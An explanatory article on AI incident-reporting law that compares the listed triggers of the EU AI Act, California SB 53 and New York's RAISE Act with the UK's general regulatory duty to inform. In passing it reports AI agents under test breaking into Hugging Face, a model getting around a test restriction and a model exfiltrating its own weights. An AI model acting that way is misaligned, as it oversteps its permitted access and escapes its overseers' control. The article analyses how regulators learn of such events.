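# Open-ended duties to inform and listed incident triggers in AI law

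## Lists of reportable incidents and general duties to inform

Some AI laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority. The European Union's general AI statute, the AI Act, contains such a rule, as does California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will impose one from 1 January 2027. Each statute lists and defines the events that a company must report, and the duty covers only those events. British financial regulation goes further by also requiring banks to tell their regulator anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told.

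When something happens inside an AI company, such as a model getting around a restriction during a test or a training run producing a system far more capable than anyone forecast, the compliance officer has to work out whom the company must tell and by when. The same question matters to regulators, because they can act only on the information they receive.

### Four ways information reaches a regulator

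The most familiar channel is the report that follows a listed trigger, where the law defines which events a company must report and sets a deadline for reporting them. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Under its final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation open, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out to compliance staff.

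Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The company must then notify the police or another public safety authority, and in New York this notice does not replace the 72-hour report, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes. The report itself is short and gives the date, a plain description of the incident, whether it involved the company's own use of the model, and the reasons the event qualifies. To give those reasons, someone at the company must match the event to the statutory definition before sending the report.

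Periodic risk reports are due on a fixed schedule, whether or not an incident has happened. California and New York both require larger developers to submit a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing Cal OES in writing, but in New York the state office has to agree. Periodic reports can include information that no incident list covers, provided that the developer assessed the relevant risk. They can also be slow. According to National Law Review, New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of the calendar quarter, so a developer could wait until 30 April to mention an event on 1 January without missing that deadline.

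Regulators can also ask companies for information. The AI Act empowers the European Commission to request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. New York requires each large developer to name a contact person and two substitutes for official inquiries, though the RAISE Act contains no express power to compel an answer. Requests work well only when the regulator knows what to ask about, so they are of little use for an event that nobody outside the company has heard of.

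The remaining channel is a general duty to inform, which requires a company to tell a regulator anything material, whether or not a rule names it. The company must judge for itself what is material and report it without waiting for a question or a scheduled date. Neither state's AI law contains such a duty, and the AI Act likewise requires incident reports only for events that meet its definition.

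### The same event under a list and under a general duty

Suppose a bank's rulebook lists two reportable events: an outage that locks customers out for more than two hours, and a theft of more than £1 million. An engineer finds that for months a flaw in the payment system has let any customer with a valid login move money out of any other customer's account. Nobody has used the flaw, and the bank repairs it the same day.

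The list requires no report because there was no outage or theft. Under a general duty, the compliance officer has to consider whether the supervisor would reasonably expect to hear about the flaw. The supervisor fairly obviously would, because other banks may run the same software and the flaw got past controls the supervisor had been relying on.

An engineer can apply a good list of reportable incidents at any hour without a lawyer, and a prosecutor can prove that a company ignored it. However, a list covers only events that its drafters thought of beforehand. A general duty to inform can cover events they did not foresee, but it leaves the company to judge what is material. The company may have its own reasons for finding a matter immaterial, or it may report everything out of nervousness and overwhelm the regulator. Drafters can also combine the two by ending a list with a catch-all clause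 that covers material events the list does not name.

California's SB 53 may protect an employee for disclosing a danger that the employer has no duty to report. The law does not require companies to report to Cal OES a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, as the think tank LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It does protect whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).

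Legislators can lengthen a list once they learn what it missed, but the two states provide for this differently. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the law covers. This yearly review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident. Under the New York State Senate text, the state office may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, and its annual reports, which begin in 2028, may recommend changes to any part of the Act. In both states, the correction comes after someone has noticed a gap, and gaps in a reporting law are hard to notice from outside.

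### Frontier models, internal deployment and automated AI research

Both state laws apply only to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Running at full speed, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that figure in just under twelve days. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts such a training run, even if it never releases the model. It becomes a large frontier developer, with further duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The AI Act has its own category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25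 operations.

Legislators care about capability and use computation as a proxy for it, because a company can estimate the figure before training begins and outsiders have some hope of checking it. The proxy is crude, since a developer with a much more efficient method could build a dangerous model below the threshold. The legislative findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

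Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, whether or not it ever releases the model. SB 53 calls this "internal use" and defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties for purposes other than development or evaluation. Both states require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, so a model used only internally triggers no such report, however heavily staff rely on it. The developer reports on that model to the state through the quarterly summaries, and through an incident report if a listed event occurs.

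The internal use that matters most for the design of reporting rules is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. This could create a feedback loop, where a model that is good at research helps build a better one, which then helps more. If the loop ran quickly, a developer's capabilities could change greatly between two quarterly summaries, with no release or injury to set off a listed trigger. How likely this is remains disputed, but a reporting rule has to account for the possibility.

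### Why events inside a developer matter before harm occurs

The opening findings of SB 53 justify early notice on the ground that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. New York's legislature copied most of this sentence but dropped the references to assessing and responding. Both versions state a concern with capabilities as they emerge, and a capability can emerge in a laboratory long before it hurts anyone, if it ever does.

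The practical argument for requiring reports before damage occurs is timing. If an intruder copies a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces, which for most purposes are the model), no later order can bring the copy back. A warning to other developers and the security services is most useful in the first hours, before any damage has occurred, but a law that requires reports only after damage would not yet require one.

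Near misses add a second argument. A near miss is an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not, often only because of luck. Investigators can learn as much about the failed control from a near miss as they would have from the accident, with far less harm. Such events can also spread beyond where they began, as happened in July 2026 when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

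There are also reasonable arguments against early reporting. Before harm occurs, the facts are usually ambiguous, and an agency without the staff to interpret them gains little from receiving more reports. The reports are also sensitive, since they may describe the abilities of unreleased models or weaknesses in a company's security. California addresses the second concern by restricting internal-use reports to officials with a specific need to know and exempting incident reports from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor may see them, but possibly with redactions for what companies call trade secrets.

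Such secrecy may well be justified, but it makes the first worry harder to settle. LawAI finds it unclear what consequences a report to Cal OES will have. Outsiders have also had no official count to rely on. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the agency's first annual report on critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027, a year after the duty began, and the statute limits that report to anonymised and aggregated information.

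### Legal status in December 2026

| Law | Who must report | Who receives reports | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models | Enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; large frontier developers also owe periodic risk reports | Cal OES | 1 January 2026 |
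| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; large frontier developers also owe periodic risk reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

California's law is the older of the two state laws. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper predicted in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act that December and the final one on 27 March 2026. In between, she negotiated amendments that adopted California's thresholds for computation and revenue, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's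 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two laws now share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

New York's new office is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), and Infobae dates the opening of its registration portal to 10 November. A week later the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. Every frontier developer must report incidents under the Act, but only large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, must register and submit quarterly summaries. Some accounts, including The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, describe the whole Act as a law for companies above that threshold. The Act's civil penalties for failing to report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only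 to large developers.

More states may follow. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits. Congress could displace some of these rules, though it has not done so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main federal attempts to override state AI laws have so far been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute. The July version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would preserve more protective state laws. The full text was still unpublished at the end of that month, according to Broadband Breakfast's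 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Under both state laws, the state's agency may designate a federal reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter, and a developer that follows the federal standard satisfies the state duty. In New York, the developer would still have to send the state office a copy of each incident report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities.

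## How a general duty to inform works in UK financial regulation

Two regulators supervise British finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. Each regulator's rulebook contains a general duty to inform, and banks must comply with both.

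The FCA's general duty to inform is Principle 11 of the twelve short Principles in *PRIN 2.1 The Principles*, which apply, in whole or in part, to every firm it authorises. Principle 11 requires a firm to be open and cooperative with its regulators and to disclose appropriately "anything relating to the firm of which that regulator would reasonably expect notice". Fundamental Rule 7, in the PRA's *Fundamental Rules*, has almost the same wording but requires disclosure to the PRA.

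Openness and disclosure are separate obligations. A firm that gives a supervisor an evasive answer has failed to be open, even if it had no duty to raise the subject itself. Disclosure matters most for unforeseen events because it requires the firm to speak before anyone asks.

The duty covers a firm's unregulated activities as well as its regulated ones and takes into account the activities of other companies in its group, according to the FCA's *SUP 15.3 General notification requirements*. It also applies worldwide, so a British bank cannot withhold news of a serious problem just because it arose in a subsidiary in Singapore. A firm that breaches a Principle can be disciplined, but its customers cannot sue for damages for the breach. The introduction to the FCA's *PRIN Principles for Businesses* (2025) explains that the Principles are meant to apply in "new or unforeseen situations", and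 that firms should not assume the more detailed rules cover everything the Principles require.

### The duty applied to a plan

In 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, fined the insurance group Prudential (unconnected to the PRA) for not telling it soon enough about a planned takeover. Early in 2010 Prudential plc, the parent company, was negotiating to buy AIA, the Asian subsidiary of the American insurer AIG, for $35.5 billion. It planned to raise £14.5 billion of this from shareholders in what would have been the largest rights issue in British history. On 1 February its bankers advised it to approach the FSA by 3 February, but the directors worried about leaks, including from the FSA, and thought the deal too uncertain. On 12 February two directors met FSA supervisors for the annual discussion of strategy. They were asked detailed questions about growth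 in Asia and raising capital, but did not mention AIA. The company told the FSA on 27 February, after the press had reported the rumour. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) to the group's insurance company, The Prudential Assurance Company, imposed a £16 million fine for breaching Principle 11. It dated the start of the breach to 11 February at the latest, when nobody had yet signed an agreement. The FSA's *Final Notice* (2013) to the parent company added £14 million under a separate principle for listed companies, and the FSA also censured the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam. Prudential had abandoned the deal in June 2010, and the FSA accepted that the insurer's conduct had no actual effect on markets. But it was concerned that supervisors short of time and information might have made the wrong decision about a deal large enough to affect the stability of the financial system.

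### What the regulator would reasonably expect

Under the FSA's reading, a firm breaches Principle 11 if it is aware of information that the regulator, viewed objectively, would reasonably expect to receive, and fails to disclose it appropriately. A firm therefore cannot withhold such information just because it would prefer to keep it private or thinks it unimportant. The objective test should also protect firms from an unusually inquisitive supervisor, because a supervisor's personal wish for information is not in itself a reasonable expectation.

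The word "reasonably" limits what the regulator can demand. Firms also have some protection because the FCA must show that a firm was at fault in some way to establish a breach of any Principle. For Principle 11, the FSA held that a firm is at fault if it should reasonably have realised that it had to disclose. A firm can therefore be at fault for an honest mistake. The FSA accepted that the insurer had considered its obligations and had not broken them deliberately or recklessly, but fined it because its assessment was wrong and had been influenced by the fear of a leak.

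A serious objection to punishing firms under such a broad rule is that they need to be able to predict what will get them fined. The insurer argued this at length and proposed that, without specific guidance, the regulator should have to show that it clearly needed the information at a particular time to carry out one of its functions. The FSA rejected this test as too restrictive, but conceded that it could not properly find a breach where its own guidance suggested that the conduct was acceptable. That concession protects firms, but only where the guidance covers the point. The Upper Tribunal never ruled on the wider question of whether the rule is predictable enough, because the insurer took the case there and then withdrew it. The decision therefore gives only the regulator's own reading of Principle 11.

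The timing of the duty is harder to determine. The insurer argued that the duty began only when a company committed itself to a deal, or at least when the deal became highly likely. The FSA held that it arises as soon as something exists that the regulator would reasonably expect to hear about. A transaction's potential impact matters as much as its likelihood. A bank with a one-in-four chance of buying a small software supplier may have nothing to report yet, but if it had the same chance of completing a merger that would double its size, it could well need to telephone the regulator.

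The FSA wanted early notice because a firm cannot know how long the regulator will need or what further information it will ask for. This is sensible, but it does not establish when the firm must notify. The decision repeatedly refers to the "earliest opportunity" but states that the FSA did not rely on an unqualified duty to notify then. It fixes only the latest acceptable day for notice. Current FCA guidance is a little more practical. It says that the notice period depends on the event, but that firms should discuss relevant matters with the regulator early, before making any internal or external commitments.

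The duty to notify covers plans and possibilities as well as events. Principle 11 applies to "anything relating to the firm", a phrase that does not require the thing to have happened. The FCA's guidance removes most of the remaining doubt. Its examples of what to notify include "proposed" reorganisations and actions that a firm "proposes to take", so a board paper can be enough to trigger the duty.

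### The list in SUP 15.3

SUP 15.3, a section of the FCA's supervision manual, lists many of the matters that firms must report to the FCA, so they do not have to infer them all from the one-sentence general duty. An R after a provision's number marks a binding rule, and a G marks guidance.

The broadest binding list is in SUP 15.3.1R. The FCA requires a firm to notify it immediately of any of four matters:

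- the firm failing to meet one or more of the threshold conditions, which are the minimum standards for being authorised at all
- anything that could have a significant adverse impact on the firm's reputation
- anything that could affect its ability to keep providing adequate services and could seriously harm a customer
- anything about the firm that could have serious financial consequences for the UK financial system or for other firms.

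A firm must notify the regulator when it becomes aware, or has information that reasonably suggests, that one of the four listed matters "has occurred, may have occurred or may occur in the foreseeable future". Three of the four cover matters that "could" have a bad effect, so a firm may have to report something that might not happen and might cause no harm if it did.

Taken literally, that would cover almost everything, because nearly any matter could damage a firm's reputation if enough went wrong. To keep the duty manageable, the FCA tells firms in its guidance to weigh the probability of a future event against the severity of its outcome. SUP 15.3 sets no minimum probability and does not define the foreseeable future in months or years.

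Suppose a bank learns that the company hosting its payment system is short of cash and has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of collapsing within six months. A collapse would leave customers unable to pay rent or receive wages for several days. The bank would have a hard time justifying a decision not to tell the regulator, even though nothing has gone wrong yet and probably nothing will. A 90% chance that next month's paper statements will arrive a day late, however, would not be worth reporting.

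SUP 15.3.8G gives examples of what Principle 11 requires firms to report, such as launching a new type of product, significantly changing an important outsourcing arrangement, or taking steps that would materially change the firm's capital. The examples also include any significant failure in systems or controls, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The payment flaw in the first section's example, which no one had used, would very likely qualify.

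On 1 June 2026 the FCA added examples about harm to consumers, some with numerical thresholds. A firm should give notice of circumstances that it considers may adversely affect at least 40% of a product's customers, or may cost two or more consumers more than £10,000 each. It should also give notice if it may have to pay redress of £10 million, or of half the product's revenue in the last financial year. These figures make some decisions much easier, but compliance with Principle 11 still "includes, but is not limited to" the examples, so a problem affecting 39% of customers is not automatically exempt.

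Further rules require firms to notify the regulator of specific events, including significant breaches of regulatory rules, certain lawsuits and investigations, significant frauds, and steps towards insolvency. Some of these triggers involve almost no judgement, such as calling a meeting to consider winding up the firm, while others depend on it, such as a suspicion that an employee has been seriously dishonest.

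The PRA's notification rules are similar to the FCA's, except that a binding PRA rule requires firms to give notice of proposed restructurings, control failures and changes in capital. The FCA's guidance only gives these as examples of what the general duty covers.

| What the firm must notify | FCA provision | PRA provision |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told | Principle 11 (binding) | Fundamental Rule 7 (binding) |
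| Four serious matters, including any that may occur in the foreseeable future | SUP 15.3.1R (binding) | Notifications 2.1 (binding) |
| Proposed restructurings, significant control failures, planned changes to capital | SUP 15.3.8G (guidance on Principle 11) | Notifications 2.3 (binding) |
| Rule breaches, legal proceedings, fraud, insolvency | SUP 15.3.11R onwards (binding) | Notifications 2.4 to 2.9 (binding) |

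The UK regime therefore combines a list of notifiable matters with a general duty to inform as a backstop. A minor procedural rule confirms that the two are separate. The PRA normally requires firms to submit notifications in writing on a set form, but it makes an exception for notices given solely to comply with Fundamental Rule 7. That exception would make little sense if the list already covered every notifiable matter.

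Regulators also keep revising the list. From 18 March 2027, the PRA will replace its item on outsourcing with a fuller rule on "material third-party arrangements". Until such a revision takes effect, the general duty can cover a supplier relationship that matters to the regulator but does not fit the existing wording.

### Deciding whether to notify

A compliance officer can turn these provisions into a series of questions, starting with the list. If the list gives a clear answer, the officer does not need to argue about what the regulator would expect.

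1. **What does the firm know, and what does its information reasonably suggest?** Include plans, near misses and suspicions, along with relevant activities in other group companies and abroad. Waiting for proof may already be too late.

2. **Does a specific rule cover the matter?** If so, notify on that rule's terms, which often means immediately. If not, carry on to the next question, because a matter's absence from the list does not show that the firm can keep it to itself.

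3. **What could it lead to?** Consider the effects on customers, other firms and the financial system as well as on the firm itself. Then weigh how likely each outcome is against how bad it would be. An unlikely outcome can still require notice if it would be severe enough.

4. **Would the regulator, looking at the same facts, reasonably expect to hear?** It helps to ask what the regulator might do with the information, such as examining a failed control, checking whether other firms have the same weakness, or preparing to decide on an application. The regulator does not have to prove that it needed the information for one of these purposes, but if the firm can easily think of one, it should probably notify.

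5. **Is the firm's reason for silence relevant to the test?** Embarrassment and fear of a leak do not make the regulator's expectation any less reasonable. Guidance suggesting that the firm need not report is a much better reason, provided that it really covers the case.

6. **How much time might the regulator need?** Approach it before the firm makes commitments that would be hard to reverse. The larger the possible impact, the less certain the firm should wait to be.

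7. **How should the firm give notice?** The FCA accepts oral notice under Principle 11, but a firm should write if the matter is complex or may require the regulator to act. The PRA also requires a firm to correct information that turns out to be incomplete or has materially changed, so an early notice may need a follow-up.

8. **If the firm decides not to notify, what would change its mind?** Write down the reasons and the development that would reopen the decision, such as a second failure of the same control or a board vote to proceed. A record will not excuse a wrong answer, but it can help to show that the firm took the duty seriously, and the FSA said that it would have imposed a larger fine for a deliberate or reckless breach.

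## What must be reported under the EU AI Act

Article 55(1)(c), the AI Act's only clause on incident reports for general-purpose models, requires providers of such models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report the relevant information and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A compliance officer must establish first that the Act covers the model and then that the event is a serious incident. The deadlines and most of the detail come from Commission guidelines and a voluntary code of practice, neither of which has the force of the Act.

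### Whether the Act covers the model

A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25-operation threshold can argue to the Commission that the model does not belong in this category. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

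The company must also have placed the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, as part of a commercial activity. The supply can be free of charge, and the company can be based anywhere. The law firm Freshfields lists examples from the Commission, including offering the model through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use it), through a chatbot on a website, or as a physical copy.

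Developers produce many versions of a model, so the officer also needs to know which versions count as the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the foundational stage that gives a model its general abilities) as the same model. The model's lifecycle begins when that run starts, and later fine-tuning by the same provider does not create a new model. A company testing an unreleased version of a model that it already sells in Europe will therefore struggle to argue that an incident in the test falls outside the Act.

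A model from a new training run is a harder case. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a model reaches the market, but under the safety commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories report serious incidents throughout the lifecycle, including development before release. The Commission had said the AI Office would clarify which duties apply at that stage, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation in the guidelines. The gap matters because OpenAI was testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

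Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duty already applies to newer models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Models used only inside the developer

On the most natural reading, a developer that uses a powerful model only for its own work has not placed it on the market. It is unclear whether the Act covers such a model anyway. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, gives the arguments on both sides and favours covering most internal use, but accepts that the question is open.

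The case against covering internally used models starts from the wording of Article 2(1)(a). It applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them "into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market, even though the drafters had a phrase for internal use. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

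Pistillo's better argument for coverage relies on the difference between a model and a system. A system is a model plus the software, tools and permissions that let it do things, and a developer's staff almost always use a model in that form. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that a provider's own model counts as placed on the market once the provider integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent that engineers use in Dublin could therefore bring its underlying model within the Act. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models and exempt those built on the most capable ones.

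Another part of recital 97 weakens this argument. It says the duties for models should "in any case" not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines take the same position. Pistillo cites their example of a model "used for internal processes" as support, but the full example, as given by Freshfields, covers only internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. It therefore supports a much narrower conclusion.

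Much then depends on what "essential" means. A company whose internal model writes most of the code for its commercial chatbot would struggle to argue that this use is inessential. It would have a better case if the model is used only to explore training methods that may never reach a product. The Act also refers to own use "in the Union" without explaining how much use there is enough, so a model that only engineers in San Francisco can access may fall outside even Pistillo's argument.

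Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A general-purpose model that also reviews contracts and fixes bugs will not qualify. Whether a model built only for AI research qualifies depends on what counts as scientific. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither.

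Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and in small quantities, while product-oriented research includes improving a production process. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific, and using a model to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product-oriented. He concedes the analogy is imperfect. Scientific research can be very large, as with the Large Hadron Collider, and a general finding about how models learn may end up in a later product. Still, a developer that uses AI to build its next commercial model would struggle to fit that work within an exemption for science alone.

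### The four harms in Article 3(49)

Once the officer has decided that the Act covers the model, the next question is what happened. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it results "directly or indirectly" in any of these harms:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- a serious, irreversible disruption to how critical infrastructure is managed or run
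- a breach of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The thresholds are uneven. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a power cut that engineers fully reverse after two days might not count unless it also injured someone. The item on fundamental rights does not require the infringement to be serious, so read literally, it would include a fairly minor breach of data protection law.

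The drafters wrote this definition for AI systems, and it fits models badly. Suppose a software company builds a triage tool for hospitals on another company's model, and the tool sends home a patient who should have stayed. The tool is the system, and it has malfunctioned. The model provider supplied one component, may not be able to tell whether that component was at fault, and may learn of the case from the news. The words "directly or indirectly" help, because the model need not be the immediate cause. The Commission addresses the rest of the problem in paragraph 103 of its guidelines, which applies the definition to any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model that leads to one of the four harms.

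Replacing "system" with "model" does not fix the other mismatch, which is about timing. The Act singles out these models because of systemic risk, including reasonably foreseeable harm that could spread widely, but a serious incident requires harm that has already happened. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the legislature for defining an incident as a risk that has materialised when the Act as a whole takes a risk-based approach. The definition therefore excludes near misses, however alarming. It also excludes the discovery during training that a model is much better than expected at designing pathogens, unless that ability leads to one of the listed harms.

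The Act does not define "property", which may mean only physical property. That reading fits the word's place next to "the environment" and the Act's roots in product-safety law, which has traditionally dealt with goods that injure people or damage other goods. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted a few months after the Act, lists the destruction or corruption of data separately from damage to property, which suggests that legislators did not think "property" plainly included data. But Article 3(49) does not contain the word "physical", and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property under the right to property.

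The difference could decide whether a company has to report a cyberattack. If an AI agent deletes another company's customer database or copies its source code, the victim may lose tens of millions of euros without any physical damage. On the narrow reading, that loss would not count as the fourth harm. The third harm could apply if the database contains personal data, but source code usually doesn't contain any.

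### Serious cybersecurity breaches

The guidelines fill part of this gap. The AI Office considers the reporting duty to cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the "exfiltration" (unauthorised removal) of the model's parameters, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. The AI Office would expect a report if a thief copied a model's parameters and never used them, even though none of the four harms would have occurred.

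The guidelines justify this on the ground that a serious breach may affect the provider's other duties under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model adequately against attack. This is a sensible reason for wanting the report, but it does little to show that the breach is a "serious incident". The guidelines list breaches separately from the four harms and do not explain how a breach satisfies Article 3(49).

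It is also unclear how far the guidelines cover attacks carried out by a model. A breach "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" most naturally suggests that the provider was the victim, and the reference to the provider's cybersecurity duty supports that reading. The Code is broader and more clearly covers an agent breaking into someone else's servers, because its deadline applies where the model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach.

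The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines. A provider that ignored them and was fined would need the Court to reject that interpretation, which could take years, so most general counsel would rather send the report.

Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove compliance with the Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have assessed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it meets its duties, and the guidelines suggest that it explain how its own measures compare with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information. The Commission may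 treat a signatory's adherence to the Code as a reason to reduce a fine. It could also make the Code generally valid across the EU through an implementing act.

A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has broken a voluntary commitment. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to find a breach of the Act, whose only deadline is "without undue delay". The provider would still find it harder to argue that it had met that deadline, because it had agreed in the Code how quickly it should report.

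### Deadlines and the contents of the report

Measure 9.3 of the Code sets the deadline for the first report according to the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
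| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement, so a signatory that learns of a death on Monday but connects it to the model only on Friday could start counting on Friday. A signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, even without proof. The Code allows exceptions to the deadlines in exceptional circumstances but does not define those circumstances.

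Measure 9.1 commits providers to looking for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, so that incidents don't go unnoticed. Providers must also tell users and the companies that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting problems.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes its fields as following the information that the Code requires. Measure 9.2 lists nine items, and the first report has to include seven of them:

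1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do
7. what, if anything, the provider recommends that the authorities do.

The provider can submit the other two items later. One is an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any pattern from the provider's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn of near misses through an incident report, but only after a related event has done enough harm to require one.

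While an incident is unresolved, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. If the signatory does not know something, it should say so in the report. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Providers submit the reports through EU SEND, the document platform named in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They also use it to file the Code's safety reports and notifications of new models.

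### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Companies can easily confuse Article 73 with Article 55(1)(c) because both require reports of serious incidents and rely on the same four harms. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, not to general-purpose models as such. According to the text of Article 73 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these reports go to the market surveillance authorities of the country where the incident occurred, whereas a model provider reports to the AI Office.

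The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 that expressly excludes the model provider's duty under Article 55. The draft may show how the Commission understands a shared term such as "serious harm", but it does not settle what Article 55 requires. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, but did not postpone the model provider's duty. In the triage example, the company that built the hospital tool may therefore not yet owe a report under Article 73, while the provider of the underlying model may already owe one under Article 55.

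### Reports that do not depend on an incident

The AI Office can also learn about a model through several channels that do not require anything to have gone wrong.

| Channel | When the provider must act | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | Within two weeks of meeting the computation threshold, or of knowing that the model will meet it | Article 52 of the Act |
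| Safety and Security Framework | Within five business days of confirming the framework or an update | Code, Measure 1.4 |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market | Code, Measure 7.7 |
| Updated Model Report | When the case for the model's safety weakens materially, and normally every six months for the most capable models | Code, Measures 7.6 and 7.7 |
| Answer to an information request | When the Commission asks | Article 91 of the Act |

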